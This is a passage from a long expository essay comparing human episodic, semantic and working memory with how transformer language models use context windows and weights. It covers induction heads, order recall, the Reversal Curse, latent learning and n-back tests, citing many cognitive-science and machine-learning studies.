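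Park could reply that people need the hippocampus to acquire semantic memory but not to keep it. This fits H.M. and P.S., who retained old knowledge and struggled to learn more. It does not fit Jon, who acquired nearly all his knowledge after his injury, unless his remaining hippocampal tissue let him do so. Alternatively, Park could accept Duff and colleagues' view that semantic memory in these patients is not really intact. That would remove the contradiction, but then Park could not use the patients to show that language is independent of explicit memory.

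Park would have a stronger case for claiming that people need episodic memory, or at least a healthy hippocampus, to learn quickly and to link things that have no obvious connection. Duff and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the second ability from semantic learning in general. Adults with amnesia repeatedly described abstract figures to a partner, who had to arrange matching cards in the same order. When the patients made up the labels themselves, such as "siesta man" for a figure that looked like someone resting against a tree, they learned as fast as healthy people and remembered the labels months later. When their partners made up the labels, the patients learned little, probably because the labels seemed arbitrary to them.

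This is evidence for the weak version of the memory argument. A single exception would refute the strong version, and Jon is close to being one, but he remembers a few events and still has about half of his hippocampus.

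## Does a context window work like episodic memory?

People with hippocampal damage struggle to learn quickly and to link unrelated things, but a transformer can do both with information in its context window. If a user mentions that the password for the archive is "walrus", the model can use that fact at once, even though archives and walruses are unrelated. The window might therefore serve some of the functions of the hippocampus, even if the model never recollects an event as a person does.

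### How a model continues a sequence it has seen once

A transformer runs many attention operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Some of them, called induction heads, help the model continue a sequence that has already appeared in its context window. If the input is "violin harbour candle tiger violin", they raise the probability that the next word will be "harbour". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which a head in an early layer and one in a later layer can do this together.

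One way changes the keys that the later head searches:

1. At every position, the early head copies in the token that came just before. The record for "harbour" now includes the fact that "violin" preceded it.
2. At the second "violin", the later head searches for a position preceded by "violin". It finds "harbour" and copies it, which makes "harbour" the likely next token.

The other way changes the later head's query:

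1. At the second "violin", the early head finds the first "violin" and copies its position, which is 1.
2. The later head searches for the token that comes just after position 1. It finds "harbour" and copies it.

Neither method depends on information about violins or harbours, so researchers usually find induction heads by giving the model a string of random tokens twice. They then measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token.

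### How people recall a list

In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then say as many as they can in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before. The context maintenance and retrieval model, an influential theory of human recall, explains this with a mental context that drifts as the words go by:

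$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what that word contributes, $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector at length 1. People store each word together with the context just before it. Recalling the word brings back that context, which then cues other words with similar contexts.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.8, $\rho$ is 0.6, and someone studies the list "violin harbour candle tiger". If "start" is the context before the list, the context after "violin" is 0.6 start + 0.8 violin, and the person stores "harbour" with it. After "harbour" the context is 0.36 start + 0.48 violin + 0.8 harbour, and the person stores "candle" with it.

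Later the person recalls "harbour". Suppose the context in their mind is now three-quarters the context stored with "harbour" and one-quarter "harbour" itself. The table shows how well this mixed context matches the contexts of the other words.

| Word | Match with the context stored with "harbour" | Match with "harbour" itself | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin (one before) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
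| candle (one after) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| tiger (two after) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The context stored with "harbour" is equally similar to the contexts stored with the words on either side. But "harbour" only became part of the context after the person had studied it, so it helps them recall "candle" and not "violin". If $\beta$ were 1 and a recalled word brought back only itself, each word would lead to the next and the person would recite the list in order.

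### Matching induction heads to human recall

Ji-An and colleagues showed that this model of recall works much like an induction head that changes the query. Recalling "harbour" retrieves the context stored with it, just as the early head retrieves the position of an earlier copy. The model then uses that context as a query for the next word. Context therefore plays the role in the model that position plays in the transformer. However, context has to build up one word at a time, while a transformer can process all positions at once. Other researchers had already linked transformers to the hippocampus, but much of the later work comparing context windows with episodic memory builds on this result.

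Ji-An and colleagues also fitted the recall model to the attention scores of heads in 12 language models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of $\beta$ were in a similar range to those for people. In most of the models, disabling the 10 per cent of heads that fitted best reduced the ability to use earlier text to predict later text more than disabling heads at random did. The researchers acknowledge that these heads might matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory.

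The resemblance is weaker in models' output. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and tested them during training with 500 random tokens followed by a repeat of one from the middle. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token that had originally followed it rose roughly tenfold. Disabling the induction heads, about 5 per cent of all heads, removed the effect.

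Most of these heads covered a very short stretch of text. Their extra attention typically faded to about 37 per cent of its starting level within two to four tokens, and it faded gradually only in the forward direction. In people, the tendency to recall neighbouring items holds over a wide range of timescales.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, ran the same test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most favoured the very next word and showed almost no preference for other neighbours. One version of Mistral tended to repeat the same word instead, and Llama had hardly any preference. This looks more like reciting a list than free recall, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because people in these experiments know they are supposed to recall a list and the models had no instructions. Ji-An and colleagues measured attention scores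 before the softmax step, which exaggerates differences between scores. That may partly explain why the heads look more human than the output does.

Telling similar events apart takes more than reciting a list. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a harder test, in which the context window contained five short, partly overlapping episodes. The cue was a token that identified one episode, followed by a token that all five shared. Most models gave the highest probability to the right continuation, although several did better on recent episodes than on early ones. So a model can use its context window to distinguish similar episodes, which is one of Park's requirements for explicit memory.

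### Remembering the order of events in a book

Episodic memory also includes when things happened. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* by showing models two short passages from a book and asking which came first. They used nine books that had only recently entered the public domain, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. For comparison, they recruited 155 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* about a week earlier on average.

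| Access to the book | Correct answers (50% by guessing) |
|---|---|
| Models without the book | 49–57% |
| Models with an excerpt of up to 2,500 words in the window | 77–95% for all but one model |
| Models with an excerpt of 10,000 or 20,000 words in the window | 56–79% for the three models tested |
| Models with further training on the book | No clear improvement |
| Models with two passages that a search system retrieved | 55–67% |
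| People, from memory of the whole book | 64% for 50-word passages, 56% for 20-word passages |

Pink and colleagues conclude that the weights of current models support semantic memory but not episodic memory. Their training method may have contributed to this result. They split each book into 5,000-word chunks and labelled each chunk with the book's title, so the model had little direct information about the order of passages in different chunks. Retrieval had a similar problem because the search system returned passages in order of relevance. When it found the right passages and the researchers put them in the book's order, one model scored about 90 per cent.

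Pink and colleagues also doubt that the context window itself is a form of episodic memory, because accuracy fell as excerpts got longer. They think it is more like working memory with a vastly larger capacity.

In 2026 the same researchers gave two versions of Llama 3.1 the whole Christie novel at once. According to *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, both models got at least 70 per cent right when the passages were far apart and, like people, did worse when the passages were close together. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 97 readers.

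To check whether the models had worked out the order from the plot, the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the story but left the passages readable. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models must have had some other record of when each passage occurred.

### A single head that recovers time

To find that record, the researchers gave each model a text of 60,000 random nouns divided into 50-word passages. For each attention head, they found the direction along which its activations varied most from passage to passage. If a head keeps track of time, the passages should line up along that direction in the order in which they occurred. The researchers tested this on other texts, including a transcript from the House of Commons, using a rank correlation:

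$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If a head put four passages in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, five of the six pairs would be right and one wrong, so $\tau$ would be (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The researchers calculated $\tau$ once for the values each head stored when the model first read the passages, and again for the head's output when the same passages reappeared in the question. A head scored highly only if the same direction gave the right order both times. A high score would mean that the head had stored the time of a passage and later recovered it, which the researchers call temporal context reinstatement. In each model, one head scored far above all the others.

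They then removed the time signal from that head's output $o$ while the model was reading the two passages in the question:

$$\tilde{o} = o - (o \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the time direction, with a length of 1. If $o$ is (3, 4) and $\hat{w}$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes only the time signal. Removing this signal lowered average accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent, to near chance. No other head in the smaller model was necessary for high accuracy in this way. Strengthening the time signal improved the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9 per cent.

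In preliminary tests, the researchers found a similar head in two other models, Mistral and Qwen. Llama's head still carried the time information when they turned off the model's signal for each token's position. An untrained model had little of this information, so training seems to produce it.

This is much stronger causal evidence than the earlier fits to attention scores, but it only concerns memory for order. People may also reach similar accuracy differently, because a reader of Christie can work out the order from the plot. Asking people to read a shuffled novel was impractical, so the researchers don't know how much the readers' accuracy depended on the story.

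### Which memory errors do models share with people?

People's mistakes often reveal more about how memory works than their successes. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and two smaller models on a series of classic memory experiments. In one type, the model studies facts such as "The doctor is in the park" and then has to say whether it has seen each test fact before. The false test facts recombine familiar parts, so if the doctor was in the park and the lawyer was in the bank, a false one might put the doctor in the bank. People find this task harder when each person or place appears in several facts, which psychologists call the fan effect.

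In a version with invented names for objects and locations, GPT-4.1 recognised 97 per cent of the true pairs when each item belonged to one pair and 99 per cent when it belonged to 20, but the proportion of false pairs it accepted rose from 17 to 53 per cent. It also accepted more false pairs as the test went on and the window filled up, while still recognising the true ones. In one human study that Cao and colleagues cite, false acceptances rose from 9 to 22 per cent as the number of facts per item went from one to four. In another, people also began to miss facts they had studied, which GPT-4.1 did not.

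Another experiment used lists of related words. After studying "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", people often remember seeing "sleep", even though it was not on the list. GPT-4.1 accepted 11 per cent of such words, compared with 5 per cent of other words it hadn't studied. The difference is small, and the two smaller models accepted no words like "sleep". GPT-4.1 also recognised every word it had studied, even after a break for arithmetic problems.

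In a separate test with 12-word lists, a word's position made no difference, whereas people recall the first and last words of a list best. However, position affects people's recognition less than their recall.

Cao and colleagues think the false acceptances fit theories in which a test item seems familiar if it resembles many stored items at once. Exemplar theory explains classification in much the same way. If the model works this way, the process that makes it accept the wrong pair could also help it recognise an unfamiliar bird as a bird.

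### What a context window lacks

*Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists five properties that together distinguish episodic memory from other kinds of memory. The table uses them to compare human memory with the main ways of giving a language model information.

| Memory | Lasts | Can be reasoned about | Needs one exposure | Keeps particular instances | Keeps when, where and why |
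|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human episodic memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human working memory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human semantic memory | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Context window | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary search over stored text | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Weights after further training | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

By these criteria, a context window is like human working memory, and knowledge in the weights is like human semantic memory. None of the methods has all five properties of episodic memory. But the table leaves out how each memory works, and a context window differs from episodic memory in several ways besides being temporary.

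One difference is that attention has almost lossless access to earlier text, while people forget much of what happened to them. This matters a great deal for remembering events, but it does not obviously hinder forming concepts. A learner that has to find what eight examples have in common is better off with all eight available than with faint memories of six. The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a model can have a complete record and still use it badly. Llama 3.1 had the whole novel in its context window and still put many pairs of passages in the wrong order.

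A plain window also has no separate retrieval step. People store experiences in the connections between neurons and have to retrieve a memory before they can attend to it, whereas a transformer compares each new token directly with all the earlier ones. These comparisons take more computation as the window grows, which limits how much experience a model can draw on.

Engineers can add a retrieval step. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, divide the input into events wherever a token surprises the model. They measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token, and an event can begin where this exceeds

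$$T = \mu + \gamma\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent surprise and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the system is. If $\mu$ is 3, $\sigma$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 1, the threshold is 5. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of about 6.9, so it could start a new event.

The system then adjusts the boundaries so that each event contains similar material. When the model needs earlier information, the system retrieves the events most similar to the current text, along with their neighbours. It found a password hidden in 10 million tokens, and it did better than a model with the whole text in its window on most of the tasks in a standard set. Fountas and colleagues did this without changing the model's weights, so transformers can use a retrieval step even though ordinary context windows lack one.

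Another difference is that a context window stores every token users or developers put into it, while in people, reward and surprise influence which experiences last. Attention selects from the text, but only when the model uses it. The system that Fountas and colleagues built organises past text without choosing which parts are worth keeping. This difference in selection could affect concepts as well as memories of events, because a learner's concepts depend partly on which examples it keeps.

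The most important difference for concepts is that a model keeps nothing from the window once the text has left it. It can learn a new category from a few examples, but it cannot combine them with examples from last week's conversation unless someone supplies those again. Jon's situation was almost the reverse, because he forgot the 171 steps he had just climbed but had learned what his journeys to the laboratory usually involved. A transformer could quote a description of the climb word for word while it was in the window, but afterwards it would keep neither the description nor anything it had learned from it.

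## What is lost when experience survives only in the weights?

Unlike text in its context window, text that a model reads during training can have a lasting effect because it changes the weights. But in *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can often use information learned this way only in tasks similar to the one in which it learned it. They took the idea from experiments on rats.

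### Learning a maze before needing it

In some of these experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the rats were later put back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place. They had learned where the food and water were before they wanted either. Psychologists call this latent learning. Blodgett introduced the term in 1929, and Edward Tolman later developed the idea.

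The evidence is less clear than this description suggests. Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, called the results of latent learning experiments "highly contradictory". Results were more consistent when the maze had no food at first, but those results also had a simpler explanation. Rats learn to avoid dead ends while exploring, which would help them reach food later even if they had not learned the layout. In Jensen's experiments, exploring a maze beforehand helped rats only if there were dead ends to explore.

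An experiment with salt avoids this problem. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt solution in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days. After both drinks were removed, rats that were short of sodium preferred the compartment where they had drunk salt, while the others preferred the one where they had drunk water. When the researchers reversed which rats were short of sodium, the preferences reversed too. But rats are not flexible in every way. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found little evidence for Tolman's view that rats can work out a new shortcut when their usual path is blocked.

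Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some latent learning depends on episodic memory, and studies of rats with hippocampal damage partly support this. In 1968 Kimble and Greene found that such rats gained nothing from exploring a maze in advance, but in *Latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*, Means found that they did benefit in a T-shaped maze. The hippocampus may matter more for using the information than for acquiring it. According to *Dorsal hippocampus function in learning and expressing a spatial discrimination*, rats can learn the layout of part of a maze without the upper part of the hippocampus, but they need it to retrieve what they learned.

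The experiments in *The Role of the Hippocampus in Passive and Active Spatial Learning* come closest to what Lampinen and colleagues have in mind. Healthy rats could find a hidden platform in a pool after experimenters had simply placed them on it. Rats with hippocampal damage could not, although they could usually find it if they had swum there themselves. What these rats learned was tied more closely to what they had been doing at the time.

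### Who taught Aristotle?

Lampinen and colleagues describe the same problem in language models with three terms: an input $x$, a task cue $t$ and an answer $f(x,t)$. Suppose a training document reads "Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach? Aristotle." The first sentence is the input, the question is the task cue and the last word is the answer. The input also contains the answer to a different question, $t'$, "Who taught Aristotle?", which the document doesn't ask. That answer is latent in the document. Lampinen and colleagues predict that a model trained on it will perform as follows:

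| Question | With "Plato taught Aristotle" in the context window | With nothing in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The three successes show that the model has everything it needs to answer the last question. It has stored the fact, and it can answer the reversed question when the sentence is in its context. Lampinen and colleagues still expect it to fail, even if it has learned to answer questions of that form about other people, and even if it could have predicted that someone might ask.

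A very small network shows why. As in the linear layer described earlier, each training step adds the product of an input and an error to the weights. Let the code for Plato be (1, 0) and the code for Aristotle (0, 1), and let the weights start at zero. If the network learns in one step to answer "Aristotle" when given "Plato", its weights become

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

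Multiplying Plato's code by $W$ gives (0, 1), which is Aristotle's code, but multiplying Aristotle's code by $W$ gives (0, 0), which represents no one. The network has learned to produce Aristotle from Plato, but no training step has taught it the reverse. The memory module that Park proposed would not have this problem, because it strengthens the connection between two active units in both directions.

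A transformer is far more complicated than this network, but it often fails in the same way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure the Reversal Curse in *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. A model that has learned "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" may fail to produce his name when asked who the ninth Chancellor was. In their tests, models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. People recalling a list also move forwards more often than backwards, but this is only a tendency.

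### Four tests with perfect retrieval

If a model can reverse a fact in its context window, then putting the original document back into the window should solve the problem. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained new models on invented material. Some models had only their weights. Others had oracle retrieval, meaning the researchers chose a document with the necessary information and put it in the window, usually with some irrelevant ones. They did this in both training and the final test, with three to seven documents at a time.

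The first test used 1,000 invented things and 20 relations between them. For example, "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". The models saw all 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse. They then had to produce the other 200 reversals. They had had plenty of opportunity to learn that "fiercer" and "meeker" are opposites, so ignorance of the relation could not explain a failure.

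The second test used 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. The models saw every codebook's full definition, along with many messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The models then had to encode messages containing only those symbols, without the definition in the context window.

The third test was closer to ordinary concepts. The models read 11,000 short documents about 1,100 things arranged in categories, then answered questions with 64 options each. Some questions reversed a stated fact, and others combined two facts. For the hardest questions, the documents gave only a thing's category, and the models had to infer its properties, as someone might infer that an eagle has wings after learning only that it is a bird. In one version of the test, similar things tended to share properties, so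 a model could often guess the answer by association. In the other, the wrong options came from the same branch of the category tree as the right one, so association helped much less.

The researchers modelled the last test on the rat experiments. An agent moved through mazes that each contained 20 objects, and it could see only a small area around itself. In each maze, it practised finding 15 of the objects and often passed the other five, which it later had to find. The researchers trained some agents with rewards and others by having them copy the best routes.

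| Test | Weights alone | Weights with oracle retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals the model had not seen | Close to zero | High |
| Symbols never used in a message | Close to zero | High |
| Categories, with helpful associations | Fairly high | Fairly high |
| Categories, with fewer helpful associations | Lower | Lower, but better than weights alone |
| Objects the agent had only passed | Low, with some successes from exploring | Clearly better, but far below the practised objects |

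The models that scored close to zero could do each part of the task separately. For instance, they could recite a codebook's definition, and they could encode the unused symbols when the definition was in the context window. Much larger training batches made no notable difference, so retrieval did not help merely by adding training text. Retrieving irrelevant documents did not help either.

The category results matter most for concepts. The models could make many inferences that no document had stated from their weights alone, because the weights stored what similar things have in common. Prototype theory gives roughly the same explanation of how someone infers that an unfamiliar bird has wings. The models did worse when they needed a particular fact that was hard to infer from similar things.

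The maze results are harder to interpret. Finding an object takes many correct moves in a row, and even a model with the right record in its context window may fail to work out a route from it. Agents that copied routes also had more help than in the other tests, because the researchers retrieved only relevant journeys that had started near the agent's current position. When the researchers cut the number of mazes for the reward-trained agents from 3,072 to 100, those agents did badly on objects they had not practised finding, even with retrieval.

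### Learning to use a retrieved memory

Retrieval worked well only if the models had been trained to use information in the window. In the reversal test, one training example in eight contained a fact and its reversal together, so the model could predict the second sentence by reversing the first. Without these examples, accuracy on the new reversals fell to around 12 per cent, even though the model still had the right documents in its window. In a similar version of the codebook test, accuracy was about 6 per cent.

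The agents in the mazes also needed practice at using what they remembered. Those trained with rewards normally had five goals in a row in the same maze, so remembering what they had passed on the way to one object could help them find the next. Agents with only one goal per visit failed to find objects they had not practised finding, even with retrieval. Lampinen and colleagues think a lack of such practice may also explain why retrieval helped so little in the category test.

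Adding an external store to a model does not by itself make the model's knowledge flexible. The model also has to learn how to use what it retrieves, and it learns this slowly, through its weights. Language models trained on ordinary text get a lot of practice, because many documents repeat information in different forms. A language model can therefore reverse a new fact in its context window without special training. But it could still be poor at using retrieved records for tasks that ordinary documents rarely demonstrate, such as finding a route from a log of someone else's journey.

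### Is episodic memory the only solution?

An oracle always finds the right document, but real retrieval systems and people do not always do so. The 2026 journal version of *Latent learning* adds a test in which accuracy fell as the researchers retrieved more documents. Retrieval should be fairly easy for a question like "Who taught Aristotle?", because both the question and the document mention Aristotle. It is harder when the useful experience has little obvious connection to the present problem, which is also when flexible memory would be most valuable. The experiments show what a model could do with a perfect memory for past documents, but they do not show that current retrieval systems come close to providing one.

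Models can also sometimes connect facts from different documents without retrieval. In one experiment that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, a model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When researchers asked the model to respond as Latent's AI, it could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations, from Latent to Pangolin to German, might be enough to produce this behaviour, and that success rates in such studies are usually low. The first reply is reasonable, but it narrows their claim, because people presumably rely on chains of associations for many inferences too.

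Developers can also write out the implications of a fact and train the model on them. For example, they could use a document containing "Plato taught Aristotle" to generate another containing "Aristotle was a pupil of Plato". This avoids having to find the right document later, but someone has to guess in advance which implications will matter, whereas with retrieval that decision can wait until a question is asked.

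Varied training data may also make facts last longer. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model 20 invented facts one after another, then asked it to recall, rephrase, apply and combine the first 19. It answered 2.9 per cent of the questions correctly when the training repeated each fact as a plain statement, and still only 36.8 per cent when the training used varied examples.

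A different training method can reduce the reversal problem without any episodic memory. Instead of predicting the next token, a masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. In the small network described above, this would mean also learning to produce "Plato" from "Aristotle":

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

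Now either code retrieves the other. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more complicated mathematical account, because the model must also recognise that two names belong together when their order in the sentence changes. This account suggests that what a model learns about the names from the forward statement can still be used in the reverse order. At least part of the Reversal Curse therefore comes from the way most language models learn, not from storing knowledge in weights.

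### Failure to recall or failure to learn?

A model that cannot name Aristotle's teacher may never have learned the connection in a usable form, or it may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023) proposed that the problem lies in retrieving knowledge, not in reasoning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports this, finding that models could recognise the right answer to a reversed question even when they could not produce it. It concluded that the models had learned the association in both directions but could recall it more easily in one.

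The amnesic patient Jon recognised details of a newsreel that he could not recall. Tests that require recall can apparently underestimate what models know too.

However, recognizing the answer does not quite prove that the model learned the association in both directions. Once "Plato" appears as a possible answer, the model can use that name to retrieve the forward fact, that Plato taught Aristotle. The small one-way network could pass the same test, because it returns "Aristotle" when given "Plato", which confirms the match. So the models might be checking answers to a reversed question against a fact they learned in only one direction.

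That may be enough for using concepts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also reports that models do better on reversed questions if they can reason before answering. They might, for example, list philosophers from the right period and consider whom each one taught. People sometimes search their memories like this when they can't recall a name. This is slower than direct recall and fails if the search never turns up the right candidate, but it lets a model use one-way knowledge in the other direction without an external store.

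### The same rule task for people and transformers

Comparisons of human and machine learning are usually flawed because people and machines have learned from very different material. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, avoided this by giving people and small transformers the same kind of task. Across several experiments, 530 people took part.

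Each person saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven other pictures and seven numbers. One picture in the ring matched the middle one, and the correct answer was always the number three steps clockwise from that match. Nobody explained this rule, but people found out the right answer after each attempt. They could work out the rule or memorise which number went with each picture. The transformers received the same kind of sequence as lists of numbers.

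The researchers varied how often pictures repeated by making the probability of the $k$th most common picture proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ was 0, all 150 training trials used different pictures. When $\alpha$ was 4, one picture appeared in the middle 139 times, another nine times and a third twice. After training, one test used new pictures, so that only the rule would help. Another used familiar pictures but left the matching picture out of the ring, so that only memory would help. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

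| Training | Learner | New pictures (need the rule) | Familiar pictures (need memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | People | 86% | 7% |
| All different | Transformers | About 100% | About 10% |
| Highly repetitive | People | 17% | 97% |
| Highly repetitive | Transformers | About 10% | About 100% |

People and transformers switched between learning the rule and memorizing individual answers at about the same level of repetition, when $\alpha$ was near 1. At that stage of the study, hardly any person or transformer learned both. When half the training trials came from a varied set and half from a repetitive one, 34 per cent of people and 62 per cent of transformers learned both. Two other kinds of network did not resemble people in this way, because they learned the training trials well but did not learn to apply the rule to new pictures.

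People and transformers even seemed to apply the rule in similar ways. In another experiment, people moved a small clear window over a blurred screen, and its position showed where they were looking. Those who had learned the rule found the matching picture and then moved to the number three steps on. The transformer used an induction head, like those that continue a repeated sequence. It linked every picture to its number at once and then searched for the match, whereas people found the match first and linked only that picture to its number.

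The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied pictures first and repetitive ones later did better on new pictures than people who had the opposite order, and remembered the familiar ones equally well. (The paper's description of its methods reverses the two orders, but its results and discussion both match the account here.) The transformers gained nothing from either order. They learned whichever strategy suited the first half of training and then lost it in the second half, as networks prone to catastrophic forgetting would.

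This experiment weakens the general claim that people and transformers learn differently. When their training examples had the same balance of variety and repetition, people and transformers were much the same in whether they learned a rule or memorised answers. Some apparent differences between people and language models may therefore come from the material they learned from rather than how they learn. But Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield point out that the experiment doesn't show that both learn by the same process. The transformers in the main experiments also had only two layers.

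The study also doesn't show that people can manage without episodic memory. The researchers call memory for familiar pictures "in-weights" learning in both people and transformers, because the answer is no longer on the screen. In the transformer, the answer is in the weights. But a person who has just learned that a picture of a cat goes with 7 may well be relying on the hippocampus, since the pairing is arbitrary and only minutes old. Beth, Jon and Kate found such pairings very hard to learn. People and transformers can give the same answers while using different kinds of memory, and the difference may appear only when later learning could interfere with what they learned earlier.

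### Having a concept and applying it

A model that cannot answer who taught Aristotle still has the concept TEACHER. It can answer whom Plato taught, and it can answer the reversed question when the sentence stating the fact is in its context window. Without that sentence, it cannot get from Aristotle's name to Plato's. Of the four kinds of likeness, this problem concerns the use of knowledge, and it is weak evidence that the content or structure of the model's concepts differs from a person's.

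Having a concept is not entirely separate from using it, though. If concepts are abilities, as some philosophers think, then a model that could draw almost no inferences in new directions with a concept would hardly have it. The evidence does not suggest that models are so limited. In the category test, the weights alone supported many inferences that were not in the training documents. In the reverse dictionary task, LLaMA3-70B could usually name everyday objects from their descriptions.

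Everyday objects are an easy case because people write about them in many ways. Some writers name the moon and then describe it, while others describe it first. The loss should be greatest for things that appear in the training data rarely or always in the same form. Suppose the only sentence a model had read about donkers was "A donker is an underwater building with thick windows". It might describe a donker correctly and still fail to produce the word when someone describes the building. A person who had read the sentence once might also forget the word, but someone who remembered reading it could use it to supply either the word or the description.

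## Do transformers have a working memory?

To find Aristotle's teacher by going through a list of philosophers, a model has to retain the question, move from one candidate to the next, and avoid distraction. People do this with working memory, which holds three or four items, replaces them as the situation changes, and protects them from interference, including from similar items held a moment ago.

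Park counts the context window as working memory, but the window is also like a set of written notes, because the model can look back at the text in it. A model could do well on memory tests by looking back at that text and still be unable to hold a concept that nobody has written down.

### Looking back at the text

In the n-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. In the 2-back version, if the letters are K, T, K, R, M, R, the answer is yes for the third and sixth. A person has to remember the last two letters and, after each new letter, drop the older of the two and add the new one.

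In a 2024 study, Gong, Wan and Wang argued that ChatGPT had a capacity limit similar to a person's, because it did worse on the n-back task as n increased. Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis replied in 2025 that models failed at least partly because they misunderstood the task or lost track of which version they were doing.

Newer models no longer show the decline. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten, including n-back with n up to 3. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. The models also kept track of changing facts, such as where Alice lives after reading "Alice lives in New York" and then "Alice moved to Boston".

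These scores show that models can find the right item and use its latest value, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can hold anything in mind. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that n-back tests of language models mostly measure retrieval from the context window. In the example above, the first K is still in the window when the second arrives, so the model only has to look two places back, which a person could also do easily with a printed list.

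Wang and colleagues then had models read the material, save up to four entries, each with a short label, and answer from those entries alone. This brought scores much closer to people's on tasks such as digit span and n-back, whereas telling models to imitate a person with a limited memory usually did not. The limit is still loose, because a single entry can contain a long summary.

Even when the models' scores were similar to people's, their errors followed a different pattern. After getting one digit wrong, people also got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time. Models with the four-entry memory did so 94 per cent of the time, because they often kept the start of a list and lost the rest. Models that were only told that people have limited memories did so 56 per cent of the time, and tended to repeat the whole list with a digit or two changed in the middle.

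GPT-5.4 also had trouble applying information about human memory from one task to another. Its digit-span results became more human-like when the prompt included five people's results on that task, but hardly changed when the examples came from a word-recognition task. Someone who understood that people can hold only a few items in memory would expect the limit to affect both tasks.

### Can a model think of a number?

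Huang and colleagues tested whether a model can hold something it has not written. They asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that the model had thought of one, they asked whether it was a particular number, for example "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They asked about each number 200 times, starting a new conversation each time.

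Imagine someone who chooses 7 on 60 per cent of occasions and 3 on the rest. They will say yes to 7 60 per cent of the time, yes to 3 40 per cent of the time, and no to everything else. Whatever the person's preferences, the ten rates must add up to one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{question about } i) = 1$$

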